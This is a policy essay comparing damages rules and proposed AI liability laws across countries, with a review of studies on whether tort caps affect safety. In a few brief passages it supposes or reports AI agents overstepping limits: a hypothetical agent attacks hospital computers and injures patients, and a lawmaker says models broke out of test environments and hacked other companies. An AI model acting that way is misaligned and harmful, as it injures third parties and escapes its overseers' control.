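In three decisions in 1978, the Supreme Court of Canada limited damages for pain and suffering to C$100,000, even for the worst injuries. With inflation, the limit had reached about C$475,000 by July 2026, as Mach reports in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (2026). The leading case, *Andrews v. Grand & Toy*, concerned a young man paralysed in a traffic accident. The limit does not apply to the cost of care or lost earnings, for which the judges awarded him far more than C$100,000. They reasoned that no sum could make up for his other losses, that there was no objective way to price them, and that very large awards would burden society.

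Canadian punitive damages are also small. The largest award in a civil case so far is C$1.5 million, according to Mach. John Rice, a lawyer for Canadian families suing OpenAI in California, says that even ten times that amount would hardly punish a company that raised over $100 billion in its latest funding round. He suggests that Canadian courts may be cautious partly because large awards against public bodies would come out of public funds.

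The rules on compensation for deaths differ by province. In British Columbia, a spouse, parent or child can claim under the Family Compensation Act, but mainly for lost financial support and expenses. Campaigners for reform complain that this leaves families with almost nothing when the person who died was a child, a retired person or someone unable to earn because of a disability. Alberta pays fixed sums for bereavement. Ontario also lets siblings and grandparents claim, and compensates relatives for the loss of care, guidance and companionship. In 2021, its Court of Appeal upheld awards of C$250,000 to each parent of a woman who died in a fire.

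### Germany, England and Japan

Germany does not cap damages for pain and suffering, but judges compare each case with earlier awards. In 2021, a court in Limburg awarded €1 million, an exceptionally high sum, to a child with severe brain damage. Since 2017, close relatives of someone who dies have been able to claim damages for their grief, and the Federal Court of Justice treats €10,000 per relative as a starting point.

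English judges follow the Judicial College's guidelines. The 2024 edition puts the most serious brain injuries and paralysis at up to £493,000. For a death, the law provides a single bereavement payment, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. A husband, wife or long-term partner can claim it, as can the parents of a child under 18, who share it. Relatives who depended on the dead person's income can claim separately for its loss. English courts award exemplary damages, their version of punitive damages, in only a few situations, such as when the defendant calculated that it would profit from the wrong even after paying compensation.

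Japanese courts award damages using tables that lawyers first drew up for traffic accidents. The suggested award is ¥28 million for the most severe disabilities, and also for the death of a family's main earner. In 1997, Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment, ruling that punitive damages are contrary to public policy.

### The same injury and the same death in three places

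Suppose an AI system's error leaves a patient with permanent brain damage. Her care and lost earnings come to $4 million, and a jury free to choose the amount would value her pain and suffering at $6 million. Suppose also that, in a separate case, a ten-year-old dies after following a chatbot's advice. The parents have $20,000 in funeral and other costs, and such a jury would value the loss of their child's companionship at $6 million. The figures below assume that the claimants win but receive no punitive damages, and use exchange rates of C$1.40 to the US dollar and US$1.30 to the pound.

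| | California | British Columbia | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured patient: care and earnings | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Injured patient: pain and suffering | $6m | $0.34m | $0.64m |
| **Injured patient: total** | **$10m** | **$4.34m** | **$4.64m** |
| Child's death: costs | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Child's death: parents' loss | $6m | $0 | $20,000 |
| **Child's death: total** | **$6.02m** | **$20,000** | **$40,000** |

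The patient would recover a little over twice as much in California as in British Columbia, but the parents would recover about 300 times as much. A developer liable under Californian law could therefore justify spending up to $6 million to prevent one such death, while one liable only under British Columbian law could justify up to $20,000. Parents who develop a psychiatric illness may have a further claim, which would narrow the gap.

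The table uses the same cost of care for every place. Developers may still have to pay for care in Canada and England, despite public healthcare. British Columbia can recover the cost of treatment from whoever caused the injury, and an English claimant can recover the cost of private care from the defendant even if the public health service would provide it free.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

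The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability for defects is strict, but free and open-source software is exempt if it is not supplied commercially.

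The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A developer that controls updates can be liable for failing to provide one needed for safety.

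It is less clear whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in a product. The directive's preamble excludes information as such. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue the same. A user could reply that the defect was in the software, which the developer had designed and could have tested, rather than in the advice it produced.

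When the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's appointed representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue a company that stores, packs or ships the product. A distributor is liable if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked, and some online marketplaces can be liable too. By suing a local company, the claimant can avoid enforcing a European judgment in California. But no company has to store, pack or ship a chatbot used over the internet, and there may be no importer. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which might then be the only local company to sue. If that representative had few assets and no insurance, the claimant would still have to collect from the developer abroad.

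The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million European currency units (later euros). Germany set its cap at €85 million. If a defective medical system had injured 1,000 people in Germany and caused each of them €500,000 of harm, the cap would have reduced their average compensation to €85,000, unless they could prove negligence, to which it did not apply. The new directive forbids member states to limit liability under its rules. This abolishes a cap per event, the kind that gives a developer the least reason to stop a harm from spreading. National law still determines compensation for pain and grief, so the parents of a child who dies in Germany would still receive about €10,000 each for their grief.

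Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The German cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would abolish the country's ceiling on product liability damages. Delay matters to claimants because they cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. If a national parliament is late, judges have to interpret the existing product liability law, which may not mention software, in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

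In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as victims of discrimination or purely financial harm, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

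### Illinois bills on catastrophic harm

The main American proposals on AI liability don't put a dollar limit on what a victim can recover. Some would give developers conditional immunity, which removes liability altogether if they meet certain requirements. Others would preempt state law, or override it with federal law. The privacy association IAPP describes liability caps of $1 million to $3 million in state laws on advanced AI, but these limit the penalties a developer pays to the state for breaking those laws, not the damages it owes to injured people.

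Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give AI developers conditional immunity for very large accidents. It covers "critical harm", meaning that a model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

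A developer would escape liability for such harm if it did not cause it intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol, followed the protocol before releasing the model, and published a report on its safety tests. Developers that already have a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or let a US federal agency evaluate their models. The protocol must describe testing, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring, but the developer decides what each of these will be. A developer that writes its own standard can spend much less to escape liability than one that has to meet a court's standard of care.

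The 100-person threshold can also let a developer owe less when more people are hurt. Suppose an AI agent attacks hospital computers on its own initiative and seriously injures 150 patients, with damages averaging $2 million each. A developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing. If better monitoring had stopped the attack after 90 injuries, the developer could owe $180 million. Deliberately letting the attack continue would probably be reckless and forfeit the immunity, but the bill would still weaken the incentive to buy the monitoring system. The bill requires developers to follow their protocols only before release.

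OpenAI supported the bill, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, saw as a shift from mostly opposing restrictive bills. Munis reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) that OpenAI argued the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Its rival Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused an AI catastrophe intentionally. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

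An Illinois immunity would matter mainly when Illinois law governed the claim. It could protect a California developer from claims by people injured in Chicago, but a California court would have little reason to apply it to claims by people injured in Los Angeles or Nairobi. It would therefore reduce the developer's total liability only modestly unless other states copied it. The bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

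Anthropic backed a different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would require developers and large chatbot providers to publish a safety and child protection plan and follow it. According to Munis, developers would be liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. A third bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product.

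None of the three became law. The state senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records. In July, Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The act gives injured people no right to sue, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains, so they must rely on other laws.

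### Immunity when a professional uses AI

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act* in June 2025. It would give an AI developer immunity from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a description of its training, testing and limits, and explain its known failures to professionals. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. The developer would lose the immunity if it was reckless. It would also lose the immunity if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered failure and the omission caused the harm.

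The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that predictable standards would encourage safer development, and that the bill is not a blanket immunity because developers must disclose so much. Disclosure could help a hospital choose a safer product. But the bill defines an error to include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so it would protect developers from many ordinary negligence claims. A doctor who reasonably relied on a wrong dose might not be liable either, and the patient would then recover nothing. Even a careless doctor may be unable to pay for a $10 million injury, the problem Arlen and MacLeod found with holding only doctors responsible in American managed care.

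The bill would apply only to professionals licensed or otherwise authorised by a US federal or state authority. The developer would be immune if the drug-dosing system injured a patient in Ohio, but not if it injured a patient in Kenya in the same way and she persuaded a Californian court to hear her case, because her doctors were licensed in Kenya. The developer could then owe more for the foreign injury than for the American one. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

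### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), proposed in the U.S. Senate by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, takes the opposite approach. It would settle whether AI is a product by making it one under federal law. An injured person could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, or bring a strict liability claim for an unreasonably dangerous defect. In most design claims, the person would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Complying with safety regulations would count in the developer's favour but, unlike meeting the conditions of SB 3444, would not automatically protect it. The bill covers emotional distress and loss of companionship and does not cap damages.

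The bill would bar developers from using contracts or terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would also ban any clause that "proscribes any forum or procedure". "Proscribes" means "forbids", so the ban clearly covers a term that forbids users to sue in their home state. A term that requires them to sue in San Francisco also rules out every other court, but a developer might argue that it prescribes a forum rather than proscribing one. Congress could avoid this dispute by naming forum-selection clauses directly.

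The bill would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there. Otherwise, the Attorney General could ask a court to keep the system off the American market. The agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but the bill does not treat the appointment as consent to a court's jurisdiction. If a court had no jurisdiction over the developer, or the developer was insolvent, the company that deployed the system could be liable in its place and then seek repayment from it. Importers play a similar role under the EU directive. A local company with enough assets to pay damages would have a reason to choose a foreign supplier that was safe and could repay it.

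The bill is less helpful to foreigners injured by American AI systems. It doesn't restrict claims to Americans, but US courts presume that federal statutes don't cover events abroad unless Congress clearly intends them to. A Kenyan claimant might respond that the careless design took place in California. She would also have to overcome forum non conveniens, the doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case better heard elsewhere.

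Hawley argues that parents and other consumers should be able to sue when AI products harm them or their children. The bill's findings state that clear rules would also give companies the certainty to innovate. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Both effects are possible, since one federal standard could be more predictable than fifty state ones but also make developers pay more often. However, the bill would not replace the fifty standards, because it lets states adopt stronger protections. It would also apply to new lawsuits over old injuries, which would compensate more victims but could not change how careful developers were before those injuries.

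The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Parts of it have reappeared in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes similar rules in the draft on developers' liability and contract terms, and the draft's table of contents, published by Blackburn's office, includes the same provisions on foreign developers.

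### The SAFE AI Act and other recent proposals

Interest in liability grew in the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

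Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Market pressure does little to protect these victims, such as a company hacked by somebody else's AI agent. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, so it would not rely on victims to sue.

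Rep. Sara Jacobs argued in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that no industry gets to police itself and that companies' own models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft bill the strongest of three current federal bills on advanced AI, but criticise an 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

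### Whether federal law would override state claims

The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, and neither of the other two federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Earlier drafts would have restricted state laws. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year ban on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

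Supporters of preemption want one set of national rules so that developers don't have to follow different ones in each state. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

A federal law can override state AI regulations and still leave people free to sue. Blackburn's draft would preserve "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", which would include ordinary negligence. The RISE Act would expressly block state-law claims against developers that met its conditions. Blocking such claims could also affect people outside the United States who are harmed by a developer based in California. If Congress replaced California's negligence law with a general immunity, a Canadian suing in California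 under that state's law would lose her claim. She could still sue in British Columbia under its law, but the Canadian limit on damages would apply.

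## What studies of damages caps have found

US states have capped damages at different times, and some state courts later struck the caps down. Researchers compare safety in states that changed their law with safety in states that did not. If accidental deaths fall by 10% in states that adopt a cap and by 6% over the same years elsewhere, researchers would estimate that the cap reduced deaths by about 4%. None of the studies concerns AI. Most concern doctors and hospitals, which treat patients in one state under that state's law.

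### Whether caps reduce what defendants pay

A cap can make defendants less careful only if it lowers what they expect to lose. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on American malpractice reform. Among studies that followed states over time and examined either caps on non-economic damages or reform in general, ten findings showed less malpractice risk for doctors, measured by claims, insurance premiums or doctors' own perceptions. Three showed no clear effect and none showed an increase. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, cite an estimate that caps on non-economic damages reduce malpractice cases per 1,000 doctors by 10% to 15%.

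Juries may offset part of a cap on pain and suffering by awarding more for financial losses, which usually have no limit. The cap also gives a victim's lawyer more reason to prove large financial losses. If juries often responded this way, a study of verdicts would find that caps on non-economic damages had little effect on total compensation. That finding would not prove that juries had shifted their awards, though, and verdicts leave out the many cases that settle.

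In the first section's example, a $500,000 cap on non-economic damages cut a $10 million award to $4.5 million. If the jury raised its figure for care and lost earnings from $4 million to $6 million, the victim would receive $6.5 million. A jury has much less room to do this when a child dies and the parents have few financial losses, and none when the law caps the whole award.

### Accidental deaths

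The most surprising result comes from *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007), which studied death rates in all the states from 1981 to 2000. The study left out road deaths, which depend on speed limits and car insurance laws. Falls, poisonings, drownings, suffocation and fires caused most of the remaining deaths, while medical care and drugs caused only about 6%. The study compared states before and after each reform, allowing for differences in income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and hospital beds.

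Some of the reforms change prejudgment interest, which is interest on an award for the time between the injury and the payment. Others change the collateral-source rule, which stops a defendant from telling the jury that the victim's own insurer has already paid some of the bills. Some states now let juries hear this evidence, and others have courts subtract the insurer's payments from the award, so a careless defendant may owe nothing.

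| Reform | Change in accidental deaths | Change if each state may also have its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-economic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9%* |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1%* |
| Limits on prejudgment interest | −4.9% | −1.7%* |
| Courts subtract insurers' payments | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Juries may hear about insurers' payments | +2.4% | −1.2%* |

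Chance could easily explain the estimates with an asterisk. Caps on punitive damages had no clear effect in either version.

Rubin and Shepherd added up the estimates in the middle column and calculated that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the whole period. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper and easier to get, and that people who expect less compensation may take more care themselves. They cite evidence that vaccine prices fell when liability costs did, and that limits on malpractice awards increased the supply of emergency doctors. They could not tell from their own data which of these mechanisms was at work.

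The estimates in the right-hand column are much weaker. If a state passes a reform when its deaths are already falling relative to other states, the simpler method counts the continuing fall as an effect of the reform. Once Rubin and Shepherd allowed for such trends, the estimated effect of product liability reform, the reform closest to a software company's situation, disappeared. The estimated effect of the cap shrank and became only weakly significant.

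Two of Rubin and Shepherd's other checks also raise doubts. Where another state in the same region had a cap on non-economic damages, deaths were 2.9% lower, almost as large a difference as for a state's own cap. Rubin and Shepherd say this could mean that people crossed the border for treatment or that something else was reducing deaths across the region. They also tried to isolate the effect of reforms by predicting the reforms from the Republican share of the legislature and the number of people in legal jobs. With this method, they estimated that limits on prejudgment interest reduced accidental deaths by 58%, and it is hard to believe that a rule about interest had so large an effect.

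The advocacy group Public Citizen attacked an earlier draft as junk science in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). The draft's estimate was 14,222 deaths avoided, which rose by about 70% before publication. The study seems to give weak evidence that caps on non-economic damages reduced accidental deaths, and somewhat better evidence that letting courts subtract insurers' payments increased them.

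Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied how a different reform affected the same kind of deaths. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, even one that was only slightly to blame. Many states have limited this rule, and Carvell and colleagues found that accidental deaths fell when they did. They attribute the fall to defendants taking more care, whereas a general reduction in liability would be expected to make defendants take less. Rubin and Shepherd had found no clear effect from the same reform.

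### Hospitals and births

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that caps on non-economic damages were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. It measured these injuries with Patient Safety Indicators, which a US government agency designed to count events such as surgeons leaving an object inside a patient. According to *New Studies Show* (2014), a fact sheet by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes caps, the study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with control states. Rates of most of these events rose gradually after the caps. Infections from intravenous lines also rose, even though they rarely lead to a lawsuit, so hospitals may have become less careful in general.

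Five states that acted within three years are a small sample, and anything else that changed in them at the same time could affect the result. The published article's claim is also narrower than the 2014 draft's and concerns certain non-fatal events. Black told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that deaths did not rise: "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you." He added that doctors may have taken on riskier procedures after the caps, which would increase injuries even if they were just as careful as before.

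Other research on hospitals mostly finds smaller effects or none. Frakes and Jena (2016) studied damages caps and similar reforms in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, using national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. They concluded from the reforms' effects that liability plays at most a modest role in the quality of care. The studies of caps in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found no clear change in deaths from heart disease or after a hospital stay, although one found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps generally do not harm patients. A grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association supported their review, but the association did not determine its views.

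Active-duty patients treated on American military bases cannot sue their doctors for malpractice at all, which is a more extreme limit than a damages cap. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe two studies by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, who found that this immunity reduced diagnostic tests and hospital spending but had no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies. This is probably the best evidence that doctors can remain careful without the threat of a lawsuit. But doctors have professional reputations and deal directly with their patients, while a software company has no direct contact with most of its users.

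Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in the 25 states that changed their tort laws during those years. They compared births in the same county before and after each change, allowing each state its own trend.

| Reform | Caesarean sections | Complications that care might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-economic damages | +5% | +6% |
| Limits on joint and several liability | −7% | −13% |

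Neither reform affected complications that doctors can do little about, such as a breech baby, which supports the view that the doctors' behaviour had changed. The reforms also had no effect on the scores that measure a newborn's condition.

Currie and MacLeod argue that caps on damages lead to more Caesareans. Some doctors, they say, operate because a Caesarean is quicker and pays about twice as much as a normal delivery. The risk of a lawsuit discourages this, and a cap weakens that deterrent. Many people expect caps to reduce Caesareans instead, because they think doctors operate to protect themselves from lawsuits. Limiting joint and several liability does reduce Caesareans in Currie and MacLeod's model, because doctors pay for more of their own mistakes and fewer of the hospital's.

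The main weakness of Currie and MacLeod's study is that states often adopted both caps and limits on joint and several liability. About 60% of births under a cap also took place under these limits, and the estimates for caps changed considerably when Currie and MacLeod analysed each reform alone. Later work has not settled the matter. In the studies of Caesareans, inductions and similar procedures that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, ten findings showed that reforms reduced the use of these procedures, ten showed an increase and thirty showed no clear effect.

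### New safety technology

Caps may also affect which products companies develop. Galasso and Luo counted medical-instrument patents by inventors in each state from 1985 to 2005, a period in which 25 states adopted or lost a cap on non-economic damages. States with a cap in place had about 14% fewer of these patents, or about four fewer a year in a typical state. Most of the drop came more than five years after the change. Patents for other measuring and testing instruments showed no such effect.

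The drop comes from how fear of lawsuits affects the doctors who buy the instruments. This fear can deter a doctor from buying a promising but risky new device, but it can also persuade a doctor to buy a monitoring device that reduces the chance of an injury. Galasso and Luo conclude that the second effect was larger. The drop was greatest in specialties with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in those with few, such as dentistry.

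The researchers don't think the caps worked by reducing the manufacturers' own liability, because federal law overrides many state claims over medical devices. They measured innovation by counting patents, and some of the devices that weren't developed because of the caps may have done little for patients. Caps had no clear effect on the most frequently cited patents, which are probably the most valuable.

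Galasso and Luo cite a study of manufacturers' own liability by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which covered large companies in many industries between 1984 and 1987. On average, companies with higher product liability costs spent a larger share of their revenue on research and development. This casts doubt on the common argument that liability always discourages innovation, although research spending is not the same as safety spending.

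### Drug makers that sell in every state

Drug companies are the closest parallel to AI developers in this research because they sell the same pill with the same warnings in every state. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) models how a drug company responds when states divide liability differently between the company and local doctors. In the model, the company sets one national price and decides how many side effects to disclose, and both choices depend on its average liability across all states, weighted by sales.

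If a state with 2% of a drug's sales raises the company's share of liability there from 40% to 80%, the company's average share nationwide rises by only 0.8 percentage points, so the price and the warnings hardly change. But doctors' share in that state falls from 60% to 20%, which gives them less reason to be cautious about prescribing the drug. A law meant to punish the manufacturer can therefore increase sales of a risky product. Under a single national rule, the price would rise by as much as doctors' liability fell, which would eliminate this side effect.

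Helland and colleagues tested the model with insurance records of 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007. They treated a state as tough on drug companies if it did not cap punitive damages, and as tough on doctors if it did not cap non-economic damages for malpractice. The two kinds of liability are connected because a patient who sues a drug company often needs the doctor to testify that the warnings were inadequate. If a large punitive award is possible, the patient's lawyer has more reason to accept less money from the doctor in return for that testimony. The malpractice data fit this account, since doctors paid 13% to 14% less in medication-error cases in states without a punitive cap.

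Leaving punitive damages uncapped was associated with over 20% more prescriptions where doctors could face large malpractice awards, but made no significant difference where a cap on those awards already protected them. The effect was also smaller, and not statistically significant, for drugs that already carried the strongest official warning, because their makers had less undisclosed risk to be liable for.

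These figures measure prescriptions, and more prescriptions could mean more injuries or more successful treatment. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the simple averages differ by only 7.4% and the rest of the 20% comes from statistical adjustments that rely on the few states that changed their laws. Most importantly for AI, the study did not measure whether drug companies changed their warnings. It assumes that one state's law barely affects these companies and shows that local prescribing is consistent with that assumption.

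### Why the results conflict

Caps can affect how carefully people make a product, what it costs and how many people use it, and some of these effects can improve safety while others reduce it. In a hypothetical state of one million people, a safety device reduces a person's yearly risk of a fatal accident from 50 in a million to 20 in a million. If 40% of people own the device, there are 38 deaths a year. After a cap, the manufacturer takes less care and the owners' risk rises to 22 in a million, but the price falls and half the population now owns one. Deaths fall to 36 a year because more people own the device, even though it has become less safe.

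If the product were a power tool that protected nobody, and people without one faced no risk, the same changes would raise deaths from 8 to 11. The results from Rubin and Shepherd and from Zabinski and Black could therefore both be right, because cheaper medicine and safety equipment might prevent deaths at home while hospitals made more mistakes.

Research on shoulder surgery shows the difficulty of separating how carefully doctors work from how often they treat patients. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?* builds on the same researchers' earlier finding that surgeons operated on more older patients in states where doctors faced less liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the extra operations for broken upper arms were associated with both more successful treatments and more deaths. But the study compared states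 at a single point in time, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

States also choose whether to adopt a cap, and often pass several reforms at once. A researcher who studies only the cap may credit it with the other reforms' effects, but including them all may make the estimates too imprecise to be useful. Courtemanche and Garuccio consider this the central difficulty in the field. It also makes a finding of "no effect" hard to interpret, because a study with few states may be unable to detect a moderate change.

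Most of the older studies use a standard method that compares states adopting a cap partly with states that already have one, which can distort the results. Statisticians have understood this problem only recently. Suppose hospital errors rise by 2% a year after a cap, as hospitals slowly relax their standards. State A adopts a cap in 2000 and state B in 2005. Between 2005 and 2007, errors rise by 4% in both, so comparing B with A suggests that B's cap had no effect. Comparing B with a state that never had a cap would show the 4% rise. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that few studies of tort reform have corrected for this problem. It matters most when effects build up over time, as they seem to have done for hospital errors and medical patents.

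### What carries over to AI

None of these methods can show how a cap affects safety measures built into an AI model that people use everywhere. For example, a developer might expect to pay $100 million a year for harm worldwide, with 5% of that coming from one state and half from the United States as a whole. A company-wide safety measure costing $20 million a year would reduce harm everywhere by a quarter. Each cap in the table halves what the developer pays for harm in the place that adopts it.

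| | Exposure without the measure | Saving from the measure | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100m | $25m | Yes |
| Cap in one state | $97.5m | $24.4m | Yes |
| Cap across the United States | $75m | $18.75m | No |

A study of the state cap would correctly find that it had no effect on injuries. That finding would not apply to a national cap, which would raise injuries by a third, including in other countries.

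The comparison fails even when a state cap changes the developer's decision. If the measure cost $24.5 million, the cap in one state would be enough to make the developer drop it, and injuries would rise by a third in all fifty states. Rubin and Shepherd's method, like the others, treats a change that happens everywhere in the same year as part of a national trend, so it would estimate the cap's effect as zero. Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge a version of this problem. They note that manufacturers set the prices of drugs and many other safety products nationally, and that a comparison of states misses any effect at the national level.

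The example assumes that a developer's exposure to damages depends on where the harm occurs. If it depended on where the firm is based, a Californian cap would matter far more to a Californian developer, but comparing Californian users with Texan ones would still not show the cap's effect, because both use the same model. In ordinary product cases, the victim's state usually matters more. Rubin and Shepherd cite a survey of multistate product liability cases in which courts applied the law of a state connected with the victim 76% of the time, and only 4% of cases involved clear forum shopping.

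The findings about doctors and hospitals apply more directly to organisations that use AI than to those that develop it. A hospital decides whether its doctors must check an AI system's recommendations and how quickly to investigate errors. If the law caps the damages a hospital owes, Zabinski and Black's results suggest that it would put somewhat less effort into both and that non-fatal mistakes would increase. Confidence in this prediction should be only low to moderate, because many findings showed no effect.

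Galasso and Luo's results suggest about as strongly that such a hospital would also be less interested in buying software that monitors AI systems for errors, which would shrink the market for that software. The effect would be weaker if regulators or insurers required hospitals to use it.

Helland and colleagues' result could apply to AI systems that professionals use with clients. If one state made the developer pay more in damages and doctors pay less, doctors there might use the system more, even though the model stayed the same. An effect in that direction is plausible, but the prediction rests on one study of one industry and assumes a uniform price. Helland and colleagues note that drug companies can vary prices more easily between countries than between American states, so the effect should be weaker across national borders. Unlike a drug company in their model, a developer can also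 change its product for users in one state, for example by adding a warning or switching off a feature. Comparing states could detect such changes.

It is much more doubtful that a cap on developers' liability would save lives by making AI cheaper, as Rubin and Shepherd's explanation would suggest. A cap can't lower the price of a free chatbot, although it might persuade a company to offer a medical service that it would otherwise withhold. More use of the service would reduce deaths only if it was safer than what people would do without it. It could help people who have no doctor while harming those who stop seeing one.

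Money may also influence developers more than studies of doctors suggest. Currie and MacLeod point out that malpractice insurance covers nearly all of what American doctors owe, and that insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a careful doctor pays no less than a careless one. Doctors worry most about the stress of a lawsuit and the damage to their reputation. Drug companies, by contrast, usually pay product liability claims themselves. In 2005, a Texas jury awarded more than $250 million to the widow of a man who had taken the painkiller Vioxx, but the state's cap on punitive damages limited what she could receive to about $26 million. A developer without full insurance would have a similar sum at stake, so a cap could change its decisions more than it changes a doctor's.

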